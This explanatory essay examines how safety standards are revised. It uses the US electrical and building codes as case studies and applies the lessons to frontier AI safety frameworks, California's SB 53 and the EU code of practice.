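# How often AI safety standards should be revised and what should trigger a revision

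## How a safety standard is written, adopted and revised

A safety standard is a written set of technical or procedural requirements for keeping a product, building or activity from harming people. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards have long governed electrical wiring, buildings and medical devices, and in the past few years companies, legislatures and standards bodies have started to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Standards become outdated as their subjects change, so someone has to decide when to revise them. This decision is unusually difficult for AI because the models change within months, while evidence about what makes them safe builds up slowly.

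A code is a standard written so that a government can adopt it as law. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the best-known American example, the National Electrical Code. NFPA's *Codes & Standards Background* also uses the term for any standard that compiles extensive provisions on a broad subject.

### Drafting by consensus

Technical committees write most formal standards. The two main international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share a procedure in which national standards bodies vote (ISO/IEC, 2026). A proposal for a new standard goes ahead if two thirds of the participating bodies that vote approve it and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, name experts to do the work. Those experts produce a working draft. The committee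 then circulates a draft for at least eight weeks of comment, must respond to every comment, and repeats this process until its chair judges that the members agree. All the national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on the text, and a final approval stage leads to publication. The default voting and comment periods through that twelve-week vote total 32 weeks, excluding drafting time.

Consensus here means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantive issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they are not required to succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto.

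In the United States, the American National Standards Institute sets the basic rules for developing standards (ANSI, 2025). Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, comment and appeal. Standards developers sort the voting members into interest categories, such as producers and users. For safety standards, balance customarily means that no category holds more than a third of the seats. One acceptable rule for consensus is that a majority of the voting members vote and two thirds of those voting approve. If the committee changes the substance of a draft, the change goes out for public comment again.

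The Laser Institute of America's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which describes how the institute maintains its laser safety standards, states that ANSI approves the process behind a standard and not its content. A standard can therefore be approved because its procedure was fair and still be technically out of date.

### From publication to legal force

Publishing a standard does not make it binding. In the United States, private organisations develop model codes. PEI's *Code*, a glossary entry from a trade body for fuel-handling equipment, explains that a government agency with rule-making authority then often adopts all or part of a model code. Codes are usually adopted by reference, which means that the statute or regulation cites the code by title instead of reprinting it, and the cited text then has the force of law.

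When governments write a standard into law, they usually cite a particular edition. Citing whichever edition is current would let a private committee change the law by publishing a new one, and many jurisdictions will not accept that. If a state's regulation names the 2023 edition of the National Electrical Code, the 2026 edition does not bind electricians there until the state amends its regulation. The state may also remove parts of an edition or skip one entirely. The time between an edition's publication and the date it becomes binding is the adoption lag, and neighbouring states with different lags can enforce different editions of the same code.

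### Editions, amendments, corrections and reviews

In a review, a committee decides whether a standard's text should change, so it can meet a duty to review without revising anything. Under the ISO/IEC rules, every standard has a stability date, until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, that date can be at most five years away. Before it arrives, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. Confirmation leaves the text unchanged and can set a new stability date up to twelve years away. A single confirmation can therefore leave a first edition unchanged for 17 years, even if the committee meets every review duty. The committee may also reopen the text at any time if it considers a change necessary.

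A new edition replaces the whole document. NFPA issues a new edition of each standard every three to five years, and the work on each takes about two years, according to PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development*, an article in the plumbing trade press. An amendment changes only part of the text between editions. At ISO and IEC, it goes through the same stages as a full revision, but only the amended text is open to comment. A standard can have two amendments, and a third requires a new edition.

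NFPA has a faster procedure for urgent problems, called a tentative interim amendment. Three quarters of the committee's voting members must agree both that the change has technical merit and that it is an emergency, whereas an ordinary NFPA committee ballot needs two thirds. The subject can be quite narrow. For example, HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update* reports a recent decision by NFPA's Standards Council on a proposed interim amendment about gas venting in the National Fuel Gas Code.

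ISO/IEC allows a correction to a published standard only to fix an accidentally introduced error or ambiguity that could lead someone to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely. A correction cannot be used to update information that has gone out of date since publication. Such updates require an amendment or a new edition, even when the fix is obvious.

ISO and IEC have a lighter document for urgent needs, the Publicly Available Specification, which can pass by a simple majority after an eight-week ballot. It can last at most six years, whereas an ordinary standard has no maximum lifetime. After six years, the committee must convert the specification into another type of document or let it lapse.

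### Revising too slowly and revising too often

If a committee revises a standard too slowly, the standard keeps requiring outdated practices and omits hazards that appeared after the last edition. For example, fire rules written for a block of flats in 1985 might still require a bucket of sand on every landing but not cover electric bicycles charging in the hallway.

Revising a standard too often causes other problems. Complying with each change costs money, and a new change may arrive before anyone knows whether the previous one worked. Keeping the standard always open to revision also gives every interested party a constant reason to lobby.

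Comment periods and supermajorities guard mainly against hasty change, but they also delay revision. Whether that trade-off suits AI depends partly on how much settled knowledge there is to put in a standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field and attributes it to the speed of technical change. This is a reason to keep an early standard open to revision, but also a reason to doubt that a replacement written six months later would be any better founded.

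### What serves as an AI safety standard in late 2026

Four kinds of document set out safety practices for frontier AI, and not all of them are standards in the strict sense. No single document covers frontier AI the way the National Electrical Code covers wiring.

- Developers' safety frameworks are policies that AI companies write and publish about how they test for and handle severe risks from their own models. Most set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a new assessment.
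- The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies sign to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Despite the name it is not a code in the sense above, since no government adopts it as law.
- State laws such as California's SB 53 bind developers directly. SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.
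- Formal standards come from bodies such as ISO and IEC, whose ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI within an organisation and whose ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the regional standards bodies, write standards to support the AI Act.

Some of these documents are much easier to change than others. A company can rewrite its own framework by an internal decision, whereas an ISO committee has to go through the stages described earlier. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of five developers with international risk management standards. It finds that the frameworks were agile and specific to frontier AI, but often didn't state how the company defined risk or why it had put a threshold where it did. The standards had a mature vocabulary and decades of use in other industries, but they were abstract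 and were neither designed for frontier AI nor kept up to date with it. The company frameworks are therefore easier to revise, but they give outsiders less to check a revision against.

### The pace of change

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how fast the subject of these documents is moving. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds it by combining scores from many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models, into one scale of general capability. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. The index gets round this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark from the results of models that took several of them. For each benchmark it fits a logistic curve, which in its standard form is

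expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score about 50% on it. Results on hard tests can then place new models on the same scale as old ones that only ever took easier tests.

The index's units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without that feature was 6 points a year. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in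 the length of the tasks that models could complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it. If that relation still holds, 14 points a year means nearly three doublings a year. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 70 points over the five years that ISO and IEC allow a first edition.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The new score is further above GPT-5's than GPT-5's was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It is also about 6 points above the trend line for that date, at the very top of the range Epoch AI expected for the next leading model. This may be the start of a faster trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

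The index has limits that matter if a safety rule is tied to it. Developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. The index also measures general capability, which is different from usefulness or danger. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The index is good evidence that the technology is changing quickly, but much weaker evidence about which requirement in a given standard has stopped working.

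### Ways of deciding when to revise

Standard-setters have four main mechanisms for deciding when to revisit a standard, and they can combine them. A fixed cycle requires review or replacement at set intervals, regardless of events. Under revision after an incident, an accident or near miss is the trigger that obliges someone to act before the next scheduled date. A capability threshold requires a new assessment or stronger safeguards when a model is measured at a stated level of ability. A plan for change, written into the standard at the outset, specifies which parts may change, on what evidence and by whose decision. The argument against frequent revision by any of these mechanisms is that people need time to comply with a rule, and standard-setters need time to learn whether it works, before anyone replaces it.

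## The case for a fixed cycle and the electrical code

The US National Electrical Code has a new edition every three years. Its record is long enough to show the benefits and limits of revising a safety standard on a fixed schedule.

### What a calendar offers

Most obviously, a fixed cycle lets people plan. Manufacturers who know when the next edition will appear can design for it, and laboratories can write the tests that new products will have to pass. For example, the 1999 edition of the electrical code required bedrooms to have arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect sparking in a wire, but the requirement took effect only in January 2002. According to Hofkin's *The Coordination Between Model Codes and Standards*, UL, a product testing and standards organisation, issued a standard for the devices in February 1999, so manufacturers had almost three years to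 build them.

A fixed cycle also allows many worthwhile changes that would not qualify as emergencies. An amendment between editions has to meet that test, but at a scheduled revision the proposer only has to show that the change would be an improvement. For example, the code first required special protection for sockets beside kitchen sinks in 1987, although those sockets were no more dangerous than they had been the year before.

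Finally, a fixed cycle limits how long a change can be delayed. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Earley (2020), who was secretary of the National Electrical Code Committee for 30 years, recalls that panels sometimes approved conflicting changes late in a cycle. The committee that coordinates the panels then occasionally had to hold the items over to the next cycle. The delay does fairly little harm when the next cycle has a date, but without one, a hold could become a rejection without a vote.

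The code's supporters mostly defend its three-year cycle by pointing to the pace of invention. *Cracking the Code*, published by ESFI, a non-profit that promotes electrical safety, explains the interval as a way to take account of the latest technology and safety knowledge. ESFI's *The Electrical Safety Cycle* describes a process that begins when government agencies and laboratories identify a hazard. Someone then develops a technology to deal with it, an independent laboratory tests the product, and the code's committees consider requiring it. A fixed cycle gives the committees a regular opportunity to add such requirements.

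The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) wants states to adopt each new edition of the electrical code on the same three-year schedule. It began campaigning for this in 2012, after a few states tried to lengthen the interval. NEMA's *Strategic Initiative for the Preservation of the Three-Year Code Adoption Cycle* promises safer homes, lower energy bills and more investment. NEMA's members also sell the equipment that new editions require, so they profit from frequent revision whether or not a particular change is worth its cost. Their argument may still be right, but it needs independent support.

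### One cycle, from January 2023 to August 2025

The RV Industry Association's *2029 NEC Revision Cycle* also gives the schedule for the 2026 edition, which began on 1 January 2023. Anyone could propose a change until 7 September of that year. People submitted 3,933 proposals, according to *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code* in the electrical trade magazine EC&M.

The code-making panels, each responsible for part of the code, met from 15 to 26 January 2024 to review the proposals. At this stage a change needs a simple majority in the meeting and then two thirds in a formal ballot, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Where is the Submit a Public Input for the Next Edition link*. The ballot was due on 29 March. A correlating committee, which checks that the panels' decisions fit together, met in May, and NFPA posted the first draft, containing 1,507 revisions,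 on 10 July.

The public then had seven weeks, until 28 August, to comment on the draft, and sent in 1,800 comments. The panels met again in October and voted in December. The second draft, with 894 further revisions, came out on 21 March 2025. Anyone who still objected had four weeks to give notice of a motion to amend it, and NFPA certified 63 motions for its technical meeting on 19 and 20 June.

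NFPA's members vote on such motions, but their votes are only recommendations to its Standards Council. The Council then decides based on the entire record, as NFPA (2024) told members at the previous year's meeting. It issued the 2026 edition on 20 August 2025, and the edition took effect on 9 September. NFPA began taking proposals for the 2029 edition three weeks later.

The whole process took almost 32 months, so a new requirement can take longer to appear than the three years between editions. Someone who thought of one the day after proposals closed in September 2023 would normally have had to save it for the 2029 edition, which is due in September 2028, five years later.

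### Ground-fault protection, edition by edition

A ground fault is an unintended path for electric current to the earth, and a person can be that path. A ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) compares the current flowing into a circuit with the current coming back. If they differ by as little as 0.006 amperes, the device cuts the power before the shock can affect the heartbeat, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's fact sheet *What Is a GFCI?*

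The code first required this protection in 1968, for underwater lighting in swimming pools. The 1971 edition added outdoor sockets, effective in 1973. Bathrooms followed in 1975, garages in 1978, kitchen counters near a sink in 1987, and crawl spaces and unfinished basements in 1990. A timeline from ESFI lists later additions: all sockets serving kitchen counters in 1996, laundry areas and dishwashers in 2014, and outdoor equipment wired directly into the supply in 2020. The 2026 edition raised the limit for the outdoor rule from 50 to 60 amperes, which extended the rule to larger equipment.

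The fixed cycle let supporters pursue each extension as ordinary business, but the extensions still came slowly. The requirement reached kitchens twelve years after bathrooms, with three editions in between, although both rooms have taps and sockets.

Electrocution deaths fell steeply over the same period. The table gives selected years from ESFI's figures, and its last column shows total deaths minus those linked to consumer products.

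| Year | All electrocutions | Linked to consumer products | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1,224 | 562 | 662 |
| 1985 | 810 | 340 | 470 |
| 1995 | 560 | 230 | 330 |
| 2001 | 441 | 180 | 261 |
| 2002 | 432 | 60 | 372 |
| 2020 | 249 | 40 | 209 |

Total deaths fell by 80% between 1975 and 2020, while the US population grew by about half. The figures for consumer products are harder to use because the Commission changed how it counted deaths from 2002 onwards. Its staff could previously read fewer than half of the death certificates, and they assumed that any product-related electrocution at a home, farm or recreational site fell within the Commission's remit. Under the new method, they could read nearly all the certificates and judge most cases individually. *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Hnatov, 2009) reports that the old method gave 180 deaths for 2002 and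 the new method 60. ESFI's claim of a 95% drop in electrocutions caused by consumer products compares figures from before and after this change. The word "caused" is also too strong, because CPSC's *Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (2023) cautions that the product did not necessarily cause the death.

Even the figures from before the break give little evidence of why deaths fell. Ault's *1995 National Estimates of Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* reports that deaths linked to consumer products fell by 32% between 1985 and 1995, and all electrocutions by 31%. If household ground-fault rules had been the main reason, deaths linked to consumer products should have fallen much faster than the total, because the other deaths occurred largely at work and on power lines, where those rules do not apply. There was a modest gap between 1975 and 2001, when deaths linked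 to consumer products fell by 68% and all others by 61%. This is consistent with ground-fault devices preventing some deaths in addition to those prevented by wider improvements, such as better insulation and safer working practices, but the figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

The rules also worked slowly because the code mostly applies to new buildings and major renovations. ESFI estimates that 74.5 million homes had ground-fault protection in 2020 and cites a Consumer Product Safety Commission estimate that as many as 43 million lack it.

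Industry groups claim a larger effect. NEMA (2022) credits the devices with saving thousands of lives. ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* estimates that electrocutions would be 603% higher if the code had never required them. That would have meant about 1,750 deaths in 2020 instead of 249, more than in any year of ESFI's table, which goes back to 1968. The estimate could be right only if the devices had caused the entire decline in electrocutions and also offset decades of growth in electricity use.

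The device works by a simple, well-understood mechanism and has almost certainly saved many lives. That is good evidence for the requirement but much weaker evidence for the three-year interval. A five-year cycle might have produced the same rules a few years later, or in larger steps.

### Revising an edition before people have used it

Some electricians would prefer a five-year cycle instead of the current three-year one. NFPA accepted proposals for the 2029 edition from 30 September 2025 to 9 April 2026, and by the closing date the 2026 edition had been in effect for only seven months. Many states had not yet adopted it, so most electricians had little experience with it. The critics think this leaves revision to those who can follow the process full time, mainly large companies and retired people. They also complain that panels reword rules every three years to make them clearer but create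 new confusion. They say states can pass their own amendments if a serious hazard appears between editions.

NEMA answers that delay leaves people with less protection and keeps new equipment out of buildings. Defenders of fixed dates add that committees without a timetable can stall for many years. The second point supports having a calendar but not any particular interval. The National Electrical Safety Code, a separate code for power and telecommunications utilities, has run on a five-year calendar. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How the NESC Evolves America's Electrical Safety Code*, the public gets nine months to comment on proposed changes, compared with seven weeks for the 2026 National Electrical Code. Users then have six months after publication before the new edition takes effect. A five-year cycle can be as predictable as a three-year one. It gives people more time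 to learn how the last edition works, but mistakes in that edition last longer.

### Rules that arrive before the products

A fixed date can also put a requirement into the code before compatible equipment exists. The 2020 edition required ground-fault protection for outdoor equipment wired directly into a home's supply, including air conditioners. Newly installed units repeatedly tripped their breakers, and several jurisdictions removed, altered or postponed the rule, as EC&M's *NFPA Makes Ruling on Three TIAs Related to Sec. 210.8(F)* recounts. NFPA exempted air-conditioning equipment until 1 September 2026 through an interim amendment, and the next two editions kept the exemption. UL published a test for compatible protective devices only in August 2025. That year ACCA, a trade association for air-conditioning contractors, asked the Standards Council to extend the exemption to 2029, and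 the Council refused. The 1999 arc-fault rule also set a future effective date, but its product standard was ready almost at once.

Electric vehicle chargers led to a sharper dispute. During the 2026 cycle, a panel accepted a proposal to extend ground-fault protection to the circuits that feed permanently wired chargers. Opponents moved to strike the change at the technical meeting in June 2025 and lost. Rodney McGee, who chairs vehicle-charging standards work at the engineering body SAE International, then appealed to the Standards Council with support from Honda, Rivian and others. An opponent of the change, brycenesbitt (2025), posted the text of the appeal on an electricians' forum in *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*.

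The main technical argument was that the new rule conflicted with UL's product standards. Chargers already contain shock protection, with trip levels designed for vehicles. The devices the code would have required trip at 4 to 6 thousandths of an ampere, and a charger that meets the UL standard can exceed that in normal use. In field tests, none of the commercially available electric school buses tested could charge through such a device. Nobody sold a suitable breaker for single-phase circuits above 60 amperes.

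McGee also argued that the panel had broken NFPA's own rules. The original proposal came with no technical evidence, and the person who submitted it later asked the panel to reverse the change. The submitter has since said on a podcast that he made the proposal as a joke, according to a Motor Trend article quoted in *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*. By brycenesbitt's account, the best argument for the rule at the hearing came from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, whose representative said many public chargers are broken and the technicians who repair them need protection.

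The Standards Council normally defers to the panels and overturns a result only on "a clear and substantial basis", as NFPA (2024) put it in an earlier case. On 20 August 2025 the Council found that the charger appeal met this test, and the section reverted to its 2023 wording. In brycenesbitt's view, the opponents won on procedure and the technical question was not settled.

The restored wording has its own problems. Inspectors disagree about whether another section of the code still requires ground-fault protection for permanently wired chargers, and some installations have failed inspection as a result. A task group set up on the Council's instructions proposed an interim amendment to settle the question, but the responsible panel voted it down, according to a ballot comment in *NEC CC Proposed TIA No. 1892 Final CC Ballot Results* (Caldwell, 2026). Another voter thought the question should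 wait for the normal revision cycle.

The episode supports both sides of the argument. A proposal with no supporting evidence passed two rounds of panel voting and a members' vote, and NFPA stopped it only on the day it issued the edition. But the schedule also gave the rule's opponents three chances to object (public comment, a floor motion and an appeal), and the appeal succeeded. A faster process with fewer stages might have let the mistake through.

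### Additions that pile up

People propose changes to solve particular problems, usually by adding something. The National Electrical Code's current structure dates from 1937. NFPA's Jeff Sargent explained in 24x7, a trade magazine, that committees have since added new technologies "where they best fit based on the limitations of the existing code structure". NFPA now plans to reorganise the whole document for the 2029 edition because the old structure no longer helps workers find and apply the rules quickly. The reorganisation will move and regroup requirements without changing their technical content. Preparation began with the 2023 edition.

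The committees have reorganized the code before. Earley recalls that a task group reviewed two chapters for the 1999 edition, put new articles "where there was room" and grouped similar ones together. Regular editions make this work easier to schedule, since NFPA can spread it over several cycles and warn users in advance. But a committee would need a separate duty to ask which old requirements have stopped being useful, because a date for the next edition does not give anyone a reason to do so.

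### A deadline for a decision

NFPA's calendar produces a new edition each cycle. ISO's equivalent, the systematic review, requires only a decision, which is due within five years for a first edition, and the committee may confirm the existing text. This spares users changes made only to fill a new edition, but it can also leave outdated text in place.

The calendar duties in AI rules are closer to the ISO model. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The legislature's analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), says a large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update its frontier AI framework at least once per year". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm summary, describes the duty more strongly, saying that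 frameworks "must be updated" at least once a year. Under the "as appropriate" wording, however, a developer that reviews its framework every year and decides that no change is appropriate has complied with this provision.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's RAISE Act also calls for a review at least once a year, and enforcement begins in January 2027.

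The EU code of practice requires more of the companies that sign it. Under Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must assess their frameworks "every 12 months starting from their placing of the model on the market". They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The assessment must cover whether the company has followed its framework and whether the framework suits its models, including how the company expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months.

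The duty to update also contains the words "as appropriate", but its stated purpose in the code is to keep the information current and ensure that the framework "is at least state-of-the-art". An outsider could therefore point to a better practice elsewhere and argue that a company was wrong to leave its framework unchanged. That argument would be hard to win where experts disagree about the best practice. "State-of-the-art" also does not mean that each version must be stricter than the last.

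A yearly interval suits AI better than the electrical code's three years. On Epoch AI's trend, the best models gain about 14 points on its capabilities index in one year and about 42 in three. But the electrical code's cycle gives outsiders a regular chance to propose changes, comment on drafts and appeal. Developers conduct the yearly reviews required by SB 53 and the EU code themselves. They must explain the changes they make, but neither review duty gives the public a vote or a right of appeal over what they leave unchanged.

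The rules themselves need revision too. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the annual recommendation.

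## The case for revising less often and the building codes

Some electricians want the National Electrical Code to come out every five years. Home builders want the other codes for houses revised less often too, and they have had more success. Since 2023, legislatures in North Carolina and California have restricted how often residential codes can change.

### How the International Codes change

Most US building rules are based on the International Codes, a set of model codes published by a private body, the International Code Council (ICC). The International Residential Code covers houses, and others cover larger buildings, fire safety and energy use.

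The International Code Council (ICC) revises its building codes on a three-year cycle, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Code Development*. In the first year, committees hold two hearings on proposals for one group of codes, and in the second year they do the same for the rest. In the third year, there is a single public hearing for comments on both groups, most recently in April 2026. Government officials, most of them building code officials, then make the final decision in an online vote. Builders and manufacturers can propose changes and argue for them, but they can't take part in this final vote.

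States and cities then decide whether to adopt the new edition. California publishes a complete building code every three years. Until recently, its agencies could also make substantive changes halfway through, so the requirements for a house could change every 18 months.

### What each edition costs

*AB 306* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's analysis of a bill to pause residential code changes for six years, sets out the case for stability in detail. Architects, contractors, tradespeople, building officials and inspectors all have to learn a new rule before it can work. Under California's calendar, they had to learn new rules every 18 to 36 months. Some developers had to redesign a project more than once before building it, particularly in affordable housing, where arranging finance takes a long time.

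The schedule also left little time to learn from the last revision. California finished adopting its 2025 code in February 2025, to take effect in January 2026. State agencies scheduled workshops on amending it for 20 March 2025, more than nine months before anyone had to follow it. Agencies must estimate what a new rule will cost, and because many projects take longer than 18 months to build, they may have to do so before anyone has finished a building under the previous rules.

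Nobody adds up the total cost either. About 20 California agencies develop building standards, and they analyse the cost of each change or chapter separately, so changes that each look reasonable can add up to an unreasonable total. The bill's author cited an industry estimate that 15 years of changes had added $50,000 to $100,000 to the cost of a single-family home, but the analysis gives no method for that figure.

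Later changes may also achieve less than earlier ones. In *Testimony of Buddy Hughes* (2025), NAHB's chairman told a congressional subcommittee that most new homes are past the point where more insulation pays for itself. He described two nearly identical houses in Kansas City, one built under an amended 2018 energy code and the other under the 2021 edition. The newer code added more than $12,000 to the cost and saved $125 a year in energy. At constant prices, recovering the added cost would take more than 96 years.

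That evidence comes from a single pair of houses built by an NAHB member. ACHR News' *Debate Over Building Codes Heats Up as Housing Affordability Crisis Deepens* cites a more favourable analysis by two federal departments, which found that homeowners would be $25,000 better off over a 30-year mortgage. The two sides disagree about whether recent energy rules pay for themselves at all.

Hughes would rather governments enforce existing codes. Mortgage Professional America's *Are FEMA's new building codes really necessary?* reports his argument that homes built to codes since 2000 already offer substantial protection against disasters, and that stricter rules every three years are therefore unnecessary.

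### Who can keep up with the hearings

Frequent revision favours organisations with the resources to take part every time, such as NAHB. NAHB reviews the proposals and sends local officials a list of those it supports or opposes before they vote. The International Code Council's *NAHB construction savings claims related to ICC code changes* quotes NAHB as saying it prevailed on 78% of the proposals on which it took a position at hearings for the 2015 residential code.

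NAHB has also had influence inside the committees. Building Design+Construction, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a previously undisclosed agreement gave the association four of the 11 voting seats on two of them. The codes' energy efficiency improved by 32% in the six years before NAHB members joined the energy committee, and by less than 3% in the six years after the association's influence grew. This doesn't prove that the builders caused the slowdown, since the easiest savings may have come first.

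A slower cycle would spare smaller groups some of the expense of attending hearings. It would not by itself make the hearings fairer, because each one would matter more and a well-funded association could concentrate its money and staff on fewer of them.

### The freezes in California and North Carolina

California's legislature put a revised version of the pause into AB 130, a budget bill that took effect on 30 June 2025. The California Building Standards Commission's *AB 130* (2026) reproduces the text. From 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031, the state may not adopt new building standards affecting residential units, and cities and counties may not add their own, unless an exception applies. The law does not define "residential units", but the Commission's *Information Bulletin 25-03* (2025) interprets the term to cover all residential occupancy groups in the building code, plus detached houses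 and townhouses.

There are several exceptions:

- The state and local governments may adopt emergency standards that the Commission considers necessary to protect health and safety.
- The State Fire Marshal may amend the code for areas at risk of wildfire, and local governments may adopt rules that make homes more resistant to fire.
- Local governments may keep amendments that were already in effect on 30 September 2025.
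- State agencies may adopt the standards needed to bring the latest model codes into California's three-yearly edition.
- The state may also work on standards that would take effect from 1 January 2032.

Because the freeze has an exception for model codes, California can still adopt new editions of them, though it has mostly stopped adding its own requirements. The March 2025 version of AB 306 did not have this exception. Eckhart (2026), an NAHB vice president, left it out when he told Rhode Island senators that AB 130 prohibits any change to the residential codes except for emergencies. CALBO (2025), which represents the state's building officials, told its members that the three-year adoption cycle would continue as normal.

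AB 130 also permanently limits the changes that agencies can make between three-yearly editions, according to the Commission's *2025 Legislative Changes* (2025). It lets a developer whose model home has been approved keep building that design under the same rules for up to ten years.

North Carolina's House Bill 488 became law on 16 August 2023, when the legislature overrode the governor's veto. The state's home builders backed the bill, while many design, safety and environmental groups opposed it, according to Boling's *North Carolina Republicans Override Veto of Bill Overhauling Construction Code Commission* (2023). Boraks's *North Carolina lawmakers override veto of bill that delays building code updates* (2023) reported that the law blocks updates to key sections of the building code until 2031.

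The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2023-108* (2023) requires a new Residential Code Council to carry out a comprehensive revision of the code "only every six years", with the first taking effect on 1 January 2031. But the same subsection allows the council to amend the code periodically between those revisions, either on its own initiative or when a citizen or public body applies, so the law has less need for a separate emergency exception. Any change still needs the votes of nine of the council's 13 members, and one that adds $80 or more to the cost of a home also needs a fiscal analysis from the state budget office.

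The act did ban some amendments outright, including those on energy efficiency in homes. According to Marsilio's *House Bill 488* (2023), a summary by legislative staff, these bans expired on 1 January 2026. So 2031 is when North Carolina's next full revision is due, whereas in California it is when a prohibition ends.

North Carolina's six-year interval predates the 2023 law. The legislature approved it for homes in 2013, and the state's code council voted 9 to 7 the next year to extend it to commercial buildings (Claims Journal, 2014). The electrical code kept its three-year cycle. Supporters of the extension argued that separate cycles for homes and commercial buildings would be confusing, while opponents wanted safety improvements sooner.

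Other states are also restricting code updates. Eckhart reports that Hawaii suspended its code council's power to adopt or amend the state code and that Indiana now requires legislative approval for residential updates. In April 2026, Connecticut's lower house voted 144 to 0 to pause updates for six years and require at least 18 months' notice of each later update.

### Estimates of costs and losses avoided

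NAHB's *Government Regulation in the Price of a New Home* (Lynch, 2026) estimates what code changes have cost. *Building Codes Save* (Westcott, Parson and colleagues, 2021) presents the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimate of the disaster losses that modern codes avoid. The National Institute of Building Sciences, which Congress chartered to bring together building experts, compares costs with benefits in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018). Three federal agencies and four private sponsors funded that study.

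| | NAHB | FEMA | National Institute of Building Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Survey of 337 builders | Simulated disaster losses for buildings dating from after 2000 | Cost-benefit model of one year's new buildings |
| Comparison | Code changes over the past ten years | Code in force at construction against codes before 2000 | 2018 codes against 1990-era design |
| What it counts | Added costs, without benefits | Damage to buildings and contents from floods, hurricane winds and earthquakes | Costs, and a wider range of losses from the same hazards, including deaths, injuries and lost business |
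| Main assumptions | Average new home price of $499,500 | One-year lag after a code's adoption | 75-year building life, 2.2% discount rate |
| Result | $40,288 per new home | $1.6 billion of losses avoided a year | $13 billion saved for $1.2 billion spent, or 11:1 |

These figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The Institute's *Mitigation Saves* (2020) counts only provisions for natural hazards, which it estimates have added about 1% to construction costs since 1990. NAHB's builders attributed 12.7% of their construction costs to all code changes in the past ten years. Both figures could be right if most of the added cost comes from other provisions, such as energy rules, but NAHB doesn't break its figure down.

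Each estimate also has weaknesses. NAHB asked its members to judge how much code changes had added to their costs, and they have an interest in giving a high answer. Lynch says the study doesn't try to estimate how much regulation is excessive. FEMA promotes the adoption of codes, and encouraging adoption was one of its study's stated goals. Its $1.6 billion figure comes from a model, though it is conservative in one respect because it leaves out injuries and lost business.

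The savings in FEMA's national total also vary widely by place. Florida, Texas, California and South Carolina account for 80% of the total. Avoided hurricane wind losses average about $514 a year per modeled building in Florida but only about $12 in Texas, because many buildings there are far from the coast. In an example from FEMA's *Building Codes Save*, hurricane protection for a $300,000 house costs $4,500 and avoids $1,600 of losses a year, which is an excellent return but only possible where hurricanes are a serious threat.

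### The benefit of the latest edition

The 11:1 ratio compares the 2018 codes with building practice in about 1990. A state that already uses a recent edition needs to know what the next one would add. Suppose that five editions each add $1,000 to the cost of a house, and that each avoids the following losses over the life of the house:

| Edition | Added cost | Added losses avoided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
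| First | $1,000 | $35,000 | 35:1 |
| Second | $1,000 | $14,000 | 14:1 |
| Third | $1,000 | $4,500 | 4.5:1 |
| Fourth | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1:1 |
| Fifth | $1,000 | $500 | 0.5:1 |
| All five | $5,000 | $55,000 | 11:1 |

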